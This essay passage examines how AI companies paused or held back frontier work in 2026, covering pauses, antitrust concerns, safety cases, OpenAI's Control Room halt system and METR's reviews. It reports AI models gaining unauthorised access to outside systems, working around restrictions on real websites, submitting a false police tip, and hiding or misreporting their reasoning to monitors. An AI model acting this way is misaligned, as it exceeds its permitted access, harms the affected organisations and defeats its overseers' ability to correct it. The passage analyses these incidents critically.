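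OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* pointed out. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and each covered only part of the company's work. Both came after something had gone wrong, and a company that pauses only after an accident is relying on the first accident being small. Truman likewise took personal control of the atomic bomb only after his forces had used it on two cities, though OpenAI's accidents did far less harm.

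### Anthropic's suspended tests and withdrawn promise

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably makes those tests less realistic, which would leave the company knowing less about how its models behave online.

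People outside Anthropic were slow to learn of these actions. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Press accounts, including Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). It can still choose to pause, but it no longer promises to do so regardless of what its rivals do. Such a promise is most useful when it becomes hard to keep, because it binds leaders to a choice they made under less pressure. Without it, whether the company pauses depends on its leader's judgement at the time, and therefore on that leader's sense of responsibility.

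Anthropic replied, Axios reported in August, that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That was hard to accept even then, because on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the company's defence, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. But the Hugging Face break-in was also a failure of isolation during testing, and it led OpenAI to pause some training.

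### Fears inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

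Employees with direct knowledge of the models also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and nobody knows what share of the staff agrees. Still, their view of their leaders' sense of responsibility carries some weight, because they work for those leaders and have seen models that outsiders have not.

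OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted.

Some employees favor keeping future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic rightly responds that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face and reached the internet on 20 September were unreleased. A company can also keep using a withheld model for research, including on the next model. Withholding a release is therefore a weaker restraint than it looks, and it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

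### The request to pause cryptography research

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a company has held back. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies told the US government. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked them to pause this research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

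In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would move their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

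Later reports conflict. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA was disputing reports that it had made such a request. The companies may have refused a pause, accepted one quietly or never received a formal request.

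Withholding the methods was a change for Anthropic. In July it had published two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The later findings concerned cryptography in use, and Anthropic responded to the greater danger with more caution, giving up the scientific credit that comes with publication.

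The companies defended the research itself by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who says that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is convincing for looking for weaknesses, but less so for improving an attack once they are known. Defenders have already been told to switch to the newer methods. More work might show how urgent the switch is, but it would also produce something more damaging to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Pausing that part of the work would have done defenders little harm.

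VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He describes this as something like "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, some of the 2026 delays that look like restraint by companies may have been companies obeying the government. Some of the apparent restraint in the nuclear record may also have been obedience.

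### Competitors, investors and antitrust law

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals might not agree. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage came from demand for Astra, so it cannot explain the August pause. It may, however, have made a further slowdown seem like less of a sacrifice.

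When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI had reason to want its rivals to join in, because a company that stops alone loses time while its competitors keep training. Governments face the same prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes this argument itself and says that pausing training and evaluation of its best models put it at a competitive disadvantage.

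Investors added to the pressure. By September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios described them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public. Its directors can weigh its mission against profit because it is a public benefit corporation, but shareholders can still sell their shares if a long pause hurts revenue.

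Investors do not always oppose caution, since a serious accident would also hurt the share price. Altman said that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). His reason is mostly concern for reputation, which restrains a company only while customers, investors and officials are paying attention.

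An agreement between the companies to slow down would remove much of the penalty for doing so, but it might be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* warned that an industry-wide agreement could face an antitrust challenge.

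On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, even though the companies had no formal agreement to slow AI development. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

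The suit may fail because executives who express similar views in public have not necessarily made an agreement. It could still discourage them from discussing when to pause. A waiver is also risky because companies could use safety talks to hide ordinary collusion. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

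Altman was right that a company can pause alone without a waiver, as OpenAI did two days after the suit. But a company loses the most by pausing alone. A law that limited every company would avoid both that loss and the charge of conspiracy, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. OpenAI has asked for something close to this: collective action by the companies, together with government measures that "shift incentives". The request may be sincere, but OpenAI gives up nothing until a government acts on it.

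### Responsibility as a reason to keep building

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out their view of their duty on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their core belief is that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future. They used this belief to argue both for limiting how far AI surpasses people and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, but did not say what the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

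Anthropic's leaders have also warned about the speed of development while contributing to it. In June the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*). In September the head of its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". These leaders evidently recognise the danger but do not conclude that their own company should stop.

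The usual justification is that careful companies must stay at the frontier. If they stopped, less careful ones would build the most capable models, and the careful ones would lose their influence on government and on how others behave, as well as their ability to study the strongest systems. On this view, a leader who feels responsible for the outcome has a duty to stay ahead. The fourth condition, that duty counts against the dangerous act, then fails for much the same reason as it did for presidents who built more weapons because they feared nuclear war.

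The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a reply, published on 18 November, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments that Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's *AISN #86* (2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different complaints and agreed less than the number suggests.

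Critics rightly object that the frontier argument supports building whatever happens. On this argument, a company that is behind must catch up to have any influence, and one that is ahead must keep building to protect its lead. The argument would be a reason for restraint only if it included a point at which a careful company uses its lead to slow down. Anthropic's earlier commitments to pause came closer to setting such a point than its current statement that it "may" hold back.

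The argument has some merit, though. Anthropic could offer Mythos Preview to defenders only because it had built the model, and it could report the weaknesses in cryptography only because its models could find them. There is less evidence that a leading company's caution spreads. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, but nobody has shown that it was copying an American example.

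In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with good acts that required substantial sacrifice, but thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". That seems fair, because the frontier argument may justify working at one company rather than another, but it does not show that the most careful company is careful enough.

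### Safeguards that depend less on conscience

Some safeguards that companies adopted in 2026 would work even if a particular executive cared little about the danger. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be difficult.

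OpenAI's safety case for the run of 20 September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Because OpenAI had written it down, the breach made it clear at once that the argument for continuing no longer held, and the company stopped. A safety case can therefore be useful even when it is wrong, if someone notices the failure and has to act on it, though OpenAI both writes and judges its own.

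A second safeguard makes it easier to stop a model quickly. OpenAI's August rules and OpenAI's *Control Room*, an account of its central halt system, describe the steps:

1. Detectors watch the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
2. If the system finds concerning activity, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
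3. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.
4. Once someone decides to intervene, Control Room stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

Under these rules, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour before it stopped, with detection and human judgement taking up nearly all of that time. An hour is a long time for software that can copy files or break into a network. The system also depends on staff being willing to interrupt an expensive run, though the deadline helps because the run is paused if they are in doubt.

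OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down, so stopping is the default, as it is with nuclear weapons. But OpenAI also operates Control Room and can restart whatever it has stopped.

Outside review is the only one of these safeguards in which a company does not judge itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend.

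Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main reason the models are safe, that reason will weaken as Anthropic makes them more capable.

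The review also showed that outsiders lacked relevant evidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR's access was also limited. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to be published.

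Better access let METR reach a more specific finding the following month. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous report.

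Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's first search for cases of unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to share transcripts with METR.

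In September Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and its published criticisms suggest that they have not silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

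According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR's criticism has no automatic consequence. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though METR did not say the risk was high. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next month, and METR had no power to make it wait for a better argument.
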